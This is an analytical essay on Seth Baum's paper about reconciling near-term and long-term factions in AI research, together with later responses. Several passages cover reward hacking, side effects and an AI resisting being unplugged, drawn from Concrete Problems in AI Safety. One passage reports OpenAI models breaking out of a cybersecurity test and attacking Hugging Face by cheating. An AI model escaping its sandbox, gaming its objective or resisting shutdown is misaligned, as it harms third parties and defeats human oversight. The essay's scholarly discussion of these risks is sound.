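# Seth Baum's case for reconciling the near-term and long-term factions in AI

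## What dispute did Baum's paper address?

In 2017 Seth Baum, an American researcher who studies threats to human civilisation, published a paper about a dispute among experts in artificial intelligence. Some wanted to focus on AI systems already in use or about to arrive. Others wanted to focus on machines far more capable than any that then existed, which they thought might transform the world or end human life. Baum argued that the two groups should spend less effort on arguing with each other and more on work that would serve both.

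Baum runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a nonprofit think tank that studies dangers such as nuclear war, climate change and runaway AI. He and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 (Baum, 2015). According to his biography, Baum trained as an engineer and then earned a doctorate in geography with a dissertation on the economics of climate change. He has researched the possibility of an AI takeover since 2011, so his work put him closer to the long-term faction, though he wrote that he meant to advocate for neither.

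Baum's paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, appeared online in the journal AI & Society in June 2017 and in print in November 2018 (volume 33, issue 4, pages 565 to 572). Crossref, the registry for the DOI numbers that identify journal articles, lists it under a DOI ending in 0734-3, but the preprint on the website of Baum's institute gives one ending in 0760-1.

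Baum had made this case before the paper. He first made it in print on 6 October 2016, in a short column for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Baum, 2016). He argued that nobody had to choose between short-term and long-term threats because some actions would address both. Five weeks earlier he had said much the same in a podcast, which Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute published as *Transcript: Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016). He said there that the disagreement "only goes so far", because people on both sides seemed to him to care about the social impact of their work.

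### The two claims

Baum called the groups presentists and futurists. He stated the futurist claim as "Attention should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI" and the presentist claim as "Attention should go to existing and near-term AI." In his plain-language summary of the paper, Baum defined near-term AI as AI that exists or that someone could build within a few years. Long-term AI mainly meant advanced AI that could equal or exceed human cognition. The first definition is based on date and the second mostly on capability. The distinction therefore suits a world in which very capable AI is a long way off, which most people in the argument took for granted in 2016. In his column, Baum put superintelligent computers perhaps "decades or centuries away".

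The two claims are compatible, and Baum says some experts hold both. They compete only because attention, money and researchers' time are limited, so a call to focus on one issue sounds like a call to neglect the other. Baum also calls the division a generalisation. He based his descriptions of the two sides on reading, watching and talking to them rather than on a survey, so the descriptions are best read as a well-placed participant's impressions.

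### How the quarrel flared up

The futurist side is as old as the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines able to design better machines would far surpass human intelligence. Other pioneers, including Marvin Minsky, expected human-level machines soon. When those machines failed to appear, the field went through a lean period called an AI winter, and most researchers turned to narrow systems built for one kind of task. Baum dates the presentist faction from this shift. For decades afterwards, mainstream researchers worked on narrow AI and were expected to disown grand predictions.

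Two developments then made the old division visible again. One was the sudden success of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Self-driving cars and automated medical diagnosis began to look like products, which raised interest in near-term AI, and the same successes made the grand predictions seem less silly. The other was *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much smarter than people could escape their control and destroy them. Celebrities such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking voiced similar fears. Baum credits the book's sober tone and the standing of some of the new converts with getting the futurists taken seriously for the first time in years.

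It also provoked a backlash against them. The statement that Baum treats as representative came from Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, in a June 2016 op-ed for the New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Crawford complained that warnings about superintelligence had drawn millions of dollars and many conferences, and called them "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Crawford's main example was software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. ProPublica had found it twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as high-risk, and twice as likely to wrongly flag white defendants as low-risk. Crawford suggested that some people overlooked such problems because the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, for whom a machine predator might well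 be the biggest threat, but wrote that for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here". That October, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo took the complaint to scientists in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), published in Nature.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, had a different complaint, which people have often described imprecisely. Baum's introduction has Ng saying that worry about future AI is as unimportant as worry about overpopulation on Mars. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* preserves an interview in which Ng granted that Mars might one day have a terrible overpopulation problem, with people dying of pollution, but said "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He thought evil machines might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but could not see how to do anything useful about them in the meantime.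 *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, adding that he had no objection to committees on killer robots so long as he did not have to sit on one. He was worried about unemployment, and suggested a basic income, or paying people to study, as a remedy.

Crawford's and Ng's objections need different answers. Crawford said that talk about superintelligence did harm by taking resources from people already suffering, while Ng said that the work was premature. An opponent can answer Ng by pointing to something useful that a researcher could do today. Conn tried this on the podcast, saying that overpopulation is already a problem on Earth and asking why we shouldn't solve it now, before it becomes a problem on Mars. That reply works only if the present and future problems share a solution, which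 is what Baum had to show for AI. Conn's reply would do less to satisfy Crawford, who wanted to know who was getting the money and the conferences.

By then the dispute had reached government. The White House held four workshops on AI between May and July 2016. Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, reported that many speakers at the first two, where Crawford and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni both took part, urged a focus on short-term concerns rather than artificial general intelligence. Conn, who watched all four, also noticed that researchers would dismiss long-term worries as out of place, then describe problems of control, transparency and bias in their own work that would matter for advanced systems too. Conn worked for an organisation founded to address long-term concerns and was likely to see such overlap, but the speakers' remarks partly support the observation.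 Etzioni, after saying there was ample time for the longer-term questions, told a questioner that software would behave unexpectedly as it grew more complex.

On 12 October, six days after Baum's column, the National Science and Technology Council gave the government's view in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of superintelligent AI, reprints the main passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The council's committee held that fears about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and middle term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, while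 funding some longer-term research. Baum started from a similar premise, that one set of measures can serve both concerns, but he used it to invite people with the long-term concern into a coalition, while the committee used it to set that concern aside. The overlap between the two agendas does not by itself determine how much attention each should get.

MIRI also reprinted a submission from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, which stated that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom presented it. This supports Baum's view that presentists were the majority. But in a survey of AI researchers cited in the White House report, 80 per cent expected human-level AI eventually, half thought it had at least an even chance of arriving by 2040, and most believed it would then surpass human beings. Much of the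 scepticism was therefore probably about timing and whether anyone could do anything yet, which were the grounds Ng had given.

### Why futurists care about the long term

Baum finds two separate motives among futurists. The first is the old ambition to build a machine that can think across many domains as people do. Only a small share of AI researchers pursued it, and they accepted that their work might have no practical use for a long time. Many of them held what the researcher Ben Goertzel called the core hypothesis of their field, that creating a broad, general intelligence is a different kind of task from creating a narrow one, so nobody should expect to get there by improving a chess program or a speech recogniser. They thought long-term AI needed its own research because it was a separate scientific problem, not because of any concern about danger or ethics.

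The second motive is ethical. In Baum's account, it starts from the premise that every human life has equal value, so the lives of people not yet born arguably count as much as those of people now living. There may be vastly more future people than present ones, so an action that improves the whole course of civilisation, or prevents its end, could do more good than almost anything that helps only the present generation. For people who also believe that some future AI could kill everyone or remake the world economy, AI becomes a priority, even if such an AI is unlikely and centuries off. On this reasoning, AI matters only because it might have such effects. Baum points out that the main alternatives for a futurist are therefore nuclear war and global warming, and hardly ever near-term AI. He thinks this explains why the faction drew so many philosophers and cosmologists, and why its organisations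 had names like the Future of Humanity Institute.

Baum writes that any nonzero probability of such an outcome makes the subject worth attention. But large stakes can make up for a small probability only if something done now would change that probability, and Ng doubted that anything would. So a presentist can accept every moral premise in the argument and still decline to work on superintelligence.

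### Why presentists keep to the near term

Baum also finds more than one motive among presentists, and the most common concerns scientific practice and reputation more than society. Most AI researchers liked to work on systems they could build and test. Claims about machines of the distant future were untestable, which put them outside normal science. Such claims were also embarrassing, and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson wrote that researchers avoided the subject for fear of "losing our respectability". The field had already been through cycles of hype and collapse, so researchers had reason to fear another. Baum thinks this is why some presentists resented any mention of long-term AI.

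Researchers of this kind might give as little thought to the social effects of present-day AI as to those of future AI. The National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, judges proposals on intellectual merit and on broader impacts, and scientists often care much less about the second. Baum told Amodei on the podcast that when he raised social questions in his engineering days, his colleagues would hear him out and reply, "Okay, that's nice. Now get back to work." Amodei, an AI researcher who had just moved from Google to OpenAI, said that research depends on specialisation. He did not mind if a large part of the field left such questions to others, as long as enough people took them up.

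Other presentists do care about society, such as Crawford and Ronald Arkin, who wrote on the ethics of military robots. They focus on how existing technology affects people. Their concerns also attract attention more easily, because voters and politicians respond more readily to present problems than to distant ones. Baum draws comparisons with the neglect of climate change, whose worst effects lie in the future, and with a similar split in nanotechnology, where a mainstream majority wanted attention and funding for existing work at the expense of more transformative possibilities.

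### One principle, two conclusions

Baum brings the two sides closest together over Crawford's example of the courts. Racial bias in law enforcement was at the top of the American public agenda when he wrote, and he grants its importance. But a futurist might rank it low, on the ground that its effects on the very long run could be slight beside those of a transformative AI. Baum finds this ironic, since the principle of equality that leads people to oppose racial bias is the same one that leads futurists to pass over it. (He also says that the bias Crawford described resulted in harsher sentences for African-Americans. Crawford's claim was more careful: the risk scores were skewed, and judges varied in how far they relied on them.)

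The observation is useful because it shows that a futurist can neglect present injustice without thinking that its victims matter less. But "equality" has two meanings here. In the futurist argument, it means giving each life the same weight when adding up good and harm. A person who objects to the court software may mean that the state must not treat two defendants differently because of their race, and the number of future lives has no bearing on whether it has done so. People who oppose discrimination for that reason share less with the futurists than Baum suggests. His futurist must also assume that present injustice has little effect on the far future, and Baum says only that this is possible.

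### Why these are not "AI ethics" and "AI safety"

The split between presentists and futurists only partly matches today's split between the AI ethics community, which studies harms from AI in use, such as bias and loss of privacy, and the AI safety community, which tries to make AI systems reliable and to prevent severe harm from more capable ones. Crawford and Bostrom fit this comparison well enough, but many of the others Baum names do not.

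An engineer who wants a more accurate speech recogniser and has no interest in its social effects is a presentist but not an AI ethicist. A researcher who wants to build a superintelligence for glory, with little thought for controlling it, is a futurist, and is the sort of person safety researchers worry about. Safety work falls on both sides of Baum's division, since he counts accidents with self-driving cars and medical robots among the presentists' concerns. Amodei is hard to place in either group. On the podcast he said he was glad someone was thinking about Bostrom's extreme scenarios, but he preferred problems he could test on existing systems, hoping the results would help explain later ones.

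Baum thought it important that both factions included people interested only in the technology, and he proposed a new dividing line between those people and everyone who cared about AI's effects on society. His later description of the paper, on his home page, leaves out the people interested only in the technology and presents the paper as a call for collaboration between people who care about different aspects of "safe and ethical AI" (Baum, 2026).

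## What did Baum propose, and does the argument work?

Baum's argument for joint work has four steps:

1. Some actions improve the outcomes of both near-term and long-term AI.
2. Presentists and futurists both have reason to support those actions, so for those actions it makes no difference which kind of AI matters more.
3. Energy that goes into arguing about priority is energy that does not go into those actions.
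4. Both sides should therefore argue less and do more of the work they agree on.

The weak point is the second step. Baum writes that "either position yields the same prescriptions", but that follows only if the joint action is the best one available by both standards. An action can be good by both standards and still rank well below each side's first choice. A presentist and a futurist with limited money would then spend it on different things.

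Baum had already applied the approach to a wider set of dangers in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (2015). He borrowed the idea of "co-benefits" from climate policy, where a more efficient building cuts emissions and also saves its owner money. He argued that people who cared nothing for the far future could still help to protect it, because many of the necessary actions would benefit them anyway. But he conceded that some actions would not. Giving up a dangerous technology altogether might mean giving up cures for disease, and perhaps only the far future could justify that. He recommended starting with the cheap and popular actions. He is less cautious in the later paper, where he writes that the best opportunities "require no compromise or other sacrifice".

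### A new dividing line

Baum proposed a new division between what he called societalists, who think people should develop AI for its effects on society, and intellectualists, who think people should develop it for its own sake, as a scientific achievement. Crawford and Bostrom would both be societalists, and their opponents would be researchers absorbed in the technology.

Societalists could still do intellectually ambitious work, and Baum expected them to go on disagreeing about which impacts mattered most. His brief defence of their position is that scientists are not above the law or morality, and that everyone has a responsibility to help society.

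To show how the argument would change, Baum rewrote the passage in which Crawford called worry about superintelligence a distraction. In his version, the distraction is "intellectual triumphalism". Prominent people celebrate AI as a triumph of science, and the science attracts millions of dollars and conferences. Baum keeps Crawford's point about inequality and adds medical products, self-driving cars and weapons. Near the end he brings back the existential threat, saying there "may be some chance" of it.

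Crawford would give up a lot by accepting this, because it makes superintelligence one more thing that deserves money and attention. The new opponents are also hard to find. Crawford named Musk and Bostrom, but Baum names nobody who thinks AI should simply be celebrated. On Conn's podcast, Baum asked Amodei whether any AI researchers had told him to forget about safety and just make systems more capable. Amodei said that none had, and that he had never met anyone who thought nobody should work on social impacts. Baum replied that the bigger problem might be people who ignored the subject. He was probably right, but people who ignore a subject are more possible recruits than a faction, and Baum treats them that way in his first measure.

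### Making it normal to care

The first measure is to change the field's social norms so that AI researchers expect one another to benefit society, an idea Baum took from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Baum recalled on Conn's podcast that Russell liked to point out that civil engineers never talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. In the Future of Life Institute's *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene likewise rejects the excuse that researchers only make tools and others decide how to use them.

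Baum's companion paper, *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), explains why he put so much weight on norms. It distinguishes rules and incentives that outsiders impose on researchers from measures that make researchers want to build beneficial systems. Outside rules usually need someone to check compliance and punish violations, though they can work with little enforcement when people agree with them, as dog owners mostly do with laws about cleaning up after their dogs. Outside rules can also backfire. Some people believe that a ban on flag burning would lead to more of it, in protest.

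Since most AI researchers work on near-term systems, Baum would recruit them by focusing on near-term issues such as discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. He expects this to help with advanced AI in two ways. Norms can last a long time, so researchers who care about the effects of today's systems would still care when advanced AI was near. And people who think about the ethics of their work might come to think about future generations, which is how many futurists became interested in the long term.

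Baum's evidence that norms last is thin. He compares them with norms against slavery, racism and sexism, but he chose those cases because the norms endured, and they had laws behind them. Norms in AI would have to survive while the technology became enormously more valuable, which is when people would be most tempted to drop them. Baum also explicitly assumes that researchers who try to help society usually succeed. Someone who founded a laboratory to make superintelligence safe, and thereby started a race to build it, would be a counterexample.

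### The vase and the superintelligence

For the second measure, technical research, Baum relied on one example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It listed five ways a machine-learning system could do harm its designer did not intend. The system might damage things outside its task, which the paper called "negative side effects", score well on its measure of success without doing what the designer wanted, go wrong where frequent human checks are impractical, do something dangerous while experimenting, or fail in conditions unlike those it was trained in.

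Suppose a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and for nothing else. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because nothing in the reward gives the vase any value. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but cannot list everything else the robot might break. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the environment. In its simplest form, the robot would maximise

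R − λ · d(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>0</sub>)

where R is the reward for moving the box, d is the distance between the present state of the world and its state at the start, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

This simple penalty gives the robot a reason to prevent all change, including changes that other people want to make. A better version compares the future under the robot's plan with the future if it stood still, so it penalizes only the changes the robot causes. But standing still can do harm, for example when the robot is holding a heavy box. The designer must also decide how to measure distance, because a room with a spinning fan can count as unchanged or constantly changing depending on the measure.

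Baum (2016) gave his own examples of the problem at two scales. A drone built to kill terrorists might also kill civilians, and a superintelligence built to work on the stock market might physically attack people. Amodei also made the connection. He told Baum on Conn's podcast that if an AI more powerful than humans had the problems in his paper, it could lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom described.

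The faults of the simple penalty make this believable. An office robot that resists every change is a nuisance that someone can unplug, but a system more capable than people with the same fault might not let anyone unplug it. A researcher who found a better penalty for the robot would have learned something about the larger danger, though that penalty might not work on the more capable system. The first experiment that Amodei and colleagues suggested was a toy world with a block to move and some vases to avoid, and researchers would learn little from it about a machine clever enough to look for loopholes.

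Both sides liked the paper. Amodei said on Conn's podcast that Etzioni, a critic of long-term worries, had told a journalist, "These are the right people asking the right questions." He added that people worried about superintelligence had been pretty positive as well. A year later, according to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he thought the research most valuable for AI safety also had substantial value for today's problems. If so, futurists could get the research they most wanted, while presentists would get research that was useful to them but possibly far from their top priority.

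It would leave out most of Crawford's concerns. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on fairness and privacy but listed them as separate problems. There is some overlap, as when Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas. Amodei partly blamed training data that consisted largely of white faces, which makes the error a failure in unfamiliar conditions. But software that scores defendants can be biased even in the conditions it was trained for.

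Raji and Dobbe (2024) raised a deeper objection in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They compared three of the five problems with real failures and found that the technical fault was seldom the main cause. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Uber had put an operator in the car because it expected failures, but the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car but relied on it too much to be ready to take over.

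Raji and Dobbe also thought the idea of an unintended side effect left out many harms. A company may know that its product harms other people and go ahead anyway. Netflix exposed its customers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations, and Raji and Dobbe doubted it would have backed down if privacy law had not allowed those customers to sue. Other harms, such as companies paying people badly to label disturbing images, happen before a system does anything, so no penalty in a robot's reward can deal with them.

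Dobbe (2025) made the same complaint about the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) continues it, arguing that safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and incentives around a technology. Its remedies include senior posts for safety staff, rewards for habitual critics and honest self-examination after near misses.

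All this lowers the near-term value of research like Amodei's. It weakens Baum's argument less, because technical research was only one of his measures, and better norms are meant to fix a bad safety culture. Managers who do not check on the driver of a test car would probably be no better at checking on a superintelligence. So the organisational remedies also look like joint measures, and may be better examples than the one Baum chose.

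### Policy for machines that do not exist yet

Baum's third measure is policy, which he thought could serve both sides in two ways. The first is by building expertise. Robots and self-driving cars had already led legal scholars to learn some technical details of AI, and Baum expected this knowledge to be useful later. He wanted more AI experts in government, both in permanent posts and on temporary fellowships like those of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Companies paid far more, so he hoped societalist norms would persuade some people to take the lower salary. In his column, Baum added that computer science had less of a tradition of working with government than biotechnology or nuclear engineering, and that libertarian views in the tech world made this worse.

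The second way is through rules and institutions that last. Laws about a fast-changing technology soon go out of date, so Baum took up a suggestion by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses to write them in general terms. His example is "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society".

The case for expertise is the stronger of the two, because an official who understands machine learning is useful whichever faction turns out to be right. The general rule helps much less, because someone has to decide which of two designs is more beneficial, and a presentist and a futurist may disagree about that for the same reasons they were already divided. Courts can apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" because they have built up a long record of decisions about what the words mean. A rule for AI would need an institution able to do the same, so the institution would matter more than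 the rule's wording.

### What would each side give up?

Invented numbers can illustrate when joint work involves no sacrifice. Suppose one unit of effort on project A, such as correcting biased court software, yields 10 points of near-term benefit and no long-term benefit. A unit on project C, such as the theory of superintelligence, yields 10 points of long-term benefit and no near-term benefit. A unit on the joint project B yields 6 points of each. Presentists and futurists each control half a unit of effort and count only their own kind of benefit.

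| Where the effort goes | Near-term benefit | Long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All on A | 10 | 0 |
| All on C | 0 | 10 |
| Half on A, half on C | 5 | 5 |
| All on B | 6 | 6 |
| Presentists on A, futurists on B | 8 | 3 |
| Presentists on B, futurists on C | 3 | 8 |

Both sides do better if everyone works on B than if they split evenly, which is the kind of case Baum had in mind. But each side would do better still if everyone worked on its favourite, which would yield 10. Joint work is therefore a sacrifice compared with winning the argument, but not compared with each side going its own way. B would have to yield at least 10 of each for neither side to give up anything. If B yielded only 4 of each, the even split would be better for both, and they should work apart.

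Even if B yields 6 of each, knowing that B is better would not be enough to get both sides to choose it. If the futurists moved to B, the presentists could stay on A and get 8 instead of 6. If the futurists stayed on C, the presentists would get 5 from A and only 3 from B. Either way the presentists do better by staying on A, and the futurists have the same reason to stay on C. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever B yields more than 5 and less than 10 of each. To settle on B, the two sides would need an agreement they could trust, or a funder who paid only for B.

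The even split also makes the proposal look better than it is, because most AI research is presentist. If presentists controlled four-fifths of the effort, working apart would yield a near-term benefit of 8 and a long-term benefit of 2, and moving everyone to B would leave the presentists worse off.

The proposal does much better with people who care about both kinds of benefit. Someone who weighs them equally would rate a unit on B at 12 and a unit on A or C at 10, and so would choose B. With these numbers, B is also the first choice of anyone who gives the near term between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight. Baum could ask the experts who hold both claims to join without sacrificing anything.

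The quarrel itself also takes effort. If each side spent a fifth of its effort on arguing, working apart would yield only 4 of each. But they could get back to 5 by leaving each other alone, without a joint project. The arguing also may not be a waste to the people who do it. If Crawford's op-ed could shift money and attention, it was worth writing by Crawford's standards.

### Converts, companies and people who would rather not build it

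A presentist might feel uneasy about the norms measure. Baum calls it a win for both sides, but part of the win for futurists is that some presentists will adopt their view, and he doesn't describe any futurists becoming presentists. Baum also sided with the futurists in the paper on catastrophic threats, where he agreed with the argument from the far future and said it did not matter why people helped the far future as long as they did. Many people think that argument is wrong, and for them a larger futurist faction is a drawback. The Carnegie Council's *Long-termism: An Ethical Trojan Horse*, for example, criticises the philosopher William MacAskill's version of the argument.

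Baum was open about what he expected, though, and persuading people by argument is not tricking them. Ethical reflection could also lead a futurist to care more about present injustice, although Baum does not mention this. The presentists might also gain researchers overall. If the new norms brought in 100 researchers to work on near-term harms and 20 of them later turned to the long term, 80 would remain. If norms last as long as Baum hopes, the measure would help with advanced AI even if nobody changed their mind.

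His two new factions leave out an obvious motive, profit. A company that develops AI to make money does so neither for the science nor for society. Baum's own research shows the problem. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 45 projects trying to build AI that could reason across many domains, most of them academic or corporate. A later survey found 72. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes one cluster of corporate projects that were active on safety and stated a goal of benefiting humanity, and another of academic projects that were not active on safety. The companies in the first cluster would count as societalists by their stated goals, but Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, warned that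 most corporate projects did not state profit as a goal, although many presumably sought it.

Baum could add a third faction without losing much, because the joint measures do not depend on there being exactly two. But norms would then have less effect, since a company researcher may care a great deal about society and still not get to decide what the company releases. Baum's proposal would have to rely more on rules and incentives, which he treats as less reliable than norms.

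The societalist claim's wording, that AI "should be developed", is also a problem, because some people on both sides think that certain kinds should not be. The organisation that published Conn's podcast later gathered a coalition of AI researchers, faith leaders, policymakers and others against "unsafe superintelligence". Among critics of present-day systems, Raji and Dobbe suggested that machine learning is unsafe for some uses. The charitable reading is that anyone who develops AI should do so for the good of society, which allows for developing nothing when that would be better. People who want to build a system and people who want to ban it can then both be societalists, but a rule to choose the more beneficial design would do little to resolve their disagreement.

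Smaller choices could also divide the two sides. Two researchers might agree to study side effects but disagree about whether to test drones that can recognise civilians or simulated agents that could resist being switched off. Baum answers that societalists can bargain and compromise, as people do in ordinary politics. That is reasonable, and it is easier to settle how to divide a grant than whether the other side's subject deserves attention at all. But the old dispute would continue inside the new faction wherever the two sides' interests differed. How often that would happen depends on how much of the useful work serves both sides, and Baum gives no estimate for AI. For catastrophic risks in general, Baum had judged that people could probably remove a large majority of the danger without appealing to the far future, and had called for quantitative research to find out.

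## How did other researchers respond, and have the two groups come together?

Baum's paper has drawn only a modest number of citations. Most of the researchers who responded to it worked in Europe, and some commented on one another's drafts. Several belonged to institutes known for studying long-term risks, so presentists seem to have had little part in the exchange. The researchers mostly accepted Baum's aim, but some asked the two sides to share less than he did, and others doubted that he had divided them in the right place.

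Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide a mistake. Baum had looked for actions that would serve both sides, but they gave each side a reason to follow the other's work even when there was no joint action to take. They argued that people with long-term concerns should watch the short term because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could affect long-term outcomes, and that people with short-term concerns could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

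The second half of that argument fills a gap in Baum's proposal, which offered futurists new recruits but gave presentists less. A lawyer drafting privacy rules, for example, would like to know what AI systems may be able to do in five years. But a presentist who thinks the forecasters are guessing, as Ng more or less did, will not value their forecasts much.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing why

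*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes a form of cooperation that requires even less common ground. Charlotte Stix was then coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Matthijs Maas worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The paper borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without settling their dispute about the reasons. Stix and Maas credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. The method suits urgent practical problems when the underlying dispute is unlikely to be resolved soon.

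One example from Stix and Maas is AI that steers what people see and do. A presentist might want to restrict it because companies already profit from watching and nudging their users. A futurist might fear that one generation could someday use such tools to impose its values on all later ones. Both can support the same transparency law. Stix and Maas expected similar agreements on military AI, on disinformation, and on how researchers should publish work that others could misuse.

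Stix and Maas's proposal requires less of people than Baum's plan to turn both sides into societalists. They said that the communities need not merge, and that variety is generally good for a field.

Stix and Maas take their evidence that cooperation helps from three earlier technologies. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003 and, in the pair's view, missed a chance to influence policy. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and set shared standards for recombinant DNA. A group of scientists and arms-control experts helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. Three chosen cases cannot show that unity caused the successes. The arms-control group also agreed on much of the theory of how nuclear deterrence worked, as well as on policy, which makes it an odd precedent for people who agree only on policy.

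Stix and Maas acknowledged several drawbacks. An agreement may collapse without warning when the technology changes, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And the parties may settle on something too vague to act on, such as a principle that developers should ensure responsible AI, when they needed a certification scheme with named tests. Baum's general rule for AI design is also too vague to act on.

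### Is time what divides them?

Other researchers thought the labels were part of the trouble. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" to answer four different questions at once:

- **Capabilities:** does the work concern today's AI or much more advanced AI?
- **Impacts:** does it concern effects on society now or far into the future?
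- **Certainty:** are the problems well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it cover harms of every size or mainly the very large ones?

Each is a matter of degree, and an issue can be near-term on one and long-term on another. Software that scores defendants already exists and has fairly well-understood faults, but it could entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. Baum's two claims are both about capabilities, so under them this would count as a near-term issue. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting such issues because neither camp considered them its own.

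Prunkl and Whittlestone also thought talk of two camps led people to misread each other. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist who had spoken at the White House workshops, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that superhuman AI was not a threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger already.

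That makes Baum's advice to argue less look too simple, because some arguments are worth having again about the right question. Etzioni had answered a claim about dates that Bostrom's case did not depend on. If the two had stopped arguing, neither would have learned what they disagreed about, which they would have needed to know before choosing a joint project.

Baum himself still divided people by time but looked for common ground in the medium term. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) defines near-term AI as systems that exist or that developers have a clear path to building, long-term AI as systems with at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI as everything in between. Baum hypothesized that some part of the medium term would matter to both sides because it would be soon enough for presentists and consequential enough for futurists. Autonomous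 weapons are his clearest example. Near-term systems could not adequately tell soldiers from civilians, but medium-term ones might, which matters to anyone worried about civilian deaths. The same weapons could also contribute to an arms race that shaped the development of more advanced AI.

Baum admitted that the medium term might instead be a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too insignificant for futurists. Both sides would have reason to care about it if today's techniques and institutions lasted until human-level AI arrived, but presentists would be unlikely to take an interest if human-level AI was 500 years off.

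He looked at four areas and found mixed support:

- Governance institutions gave the strongest support, because they tend to last. The United Nations Security Council still has the five permanent members it had after the Second World War.
- Cooperation among AI developers was a doubtful case. Treaties are hard to make, private owners have little incentive to enforce restraint, and voluntary efforts were too new to judge.
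- For companies, the answer depended on whether the steps towards human-level AI would be profitable in themselves, which Baum left for later research.
- Armed forces plan decades ahead and had already begun to study general AI, which gave the hypothesis some support, though Baum could not tell how large their role would be.

The best-supported area largely repeats Baum's earlier policy measure. He also worked out what each side ought to care about, given its values, without asking any presentists or futurists whether they actually cared about those things. He acknowledged that their actual reactions would matter more if the aim was to bring the two sides together.

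Baum's medium term assumed that civilisation-changing AI was a long way off, and many people soon stopped believing this. In June 2024 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström noted that as late as 2021 forecasts had put such AI decades away, but that they now often put it less than ten years away. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström proposed dropping the terms "near-term" and "long-term", because it was confusing to call something long-term when many leading experts thought it might happen within the decade. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) had already objected to both labels, because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future and so are hardly short-term problems, while loss of control might do serious harm within ten years.

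In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Observers told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that this was the first real case of a loss of control. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward disagreed that the system had gone rogue. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that it had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. But cheating of that sort is one of the faults Amodei and his colleagues listed in 2016. Someone who held strictly to Baum's presentist claim would now have to give some attention to a problem that used to belong to the futurists.

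The two groups still disagree, but less about timing. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, the ethics and safety communities differ mainly in how likely they think AI is to escape human control. Prunkl and Whittlestone would call this a dispute about certainty. One incident with limited damage will not settle it, but it gives both sides a case to examine together.

### Who works with whom?

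Two studies have tried to measure how far the communities have come together. Both compare AI ethics with AI safety. These groups are not the same as Baum's two factions, so the studies test his proposal only indirectly.

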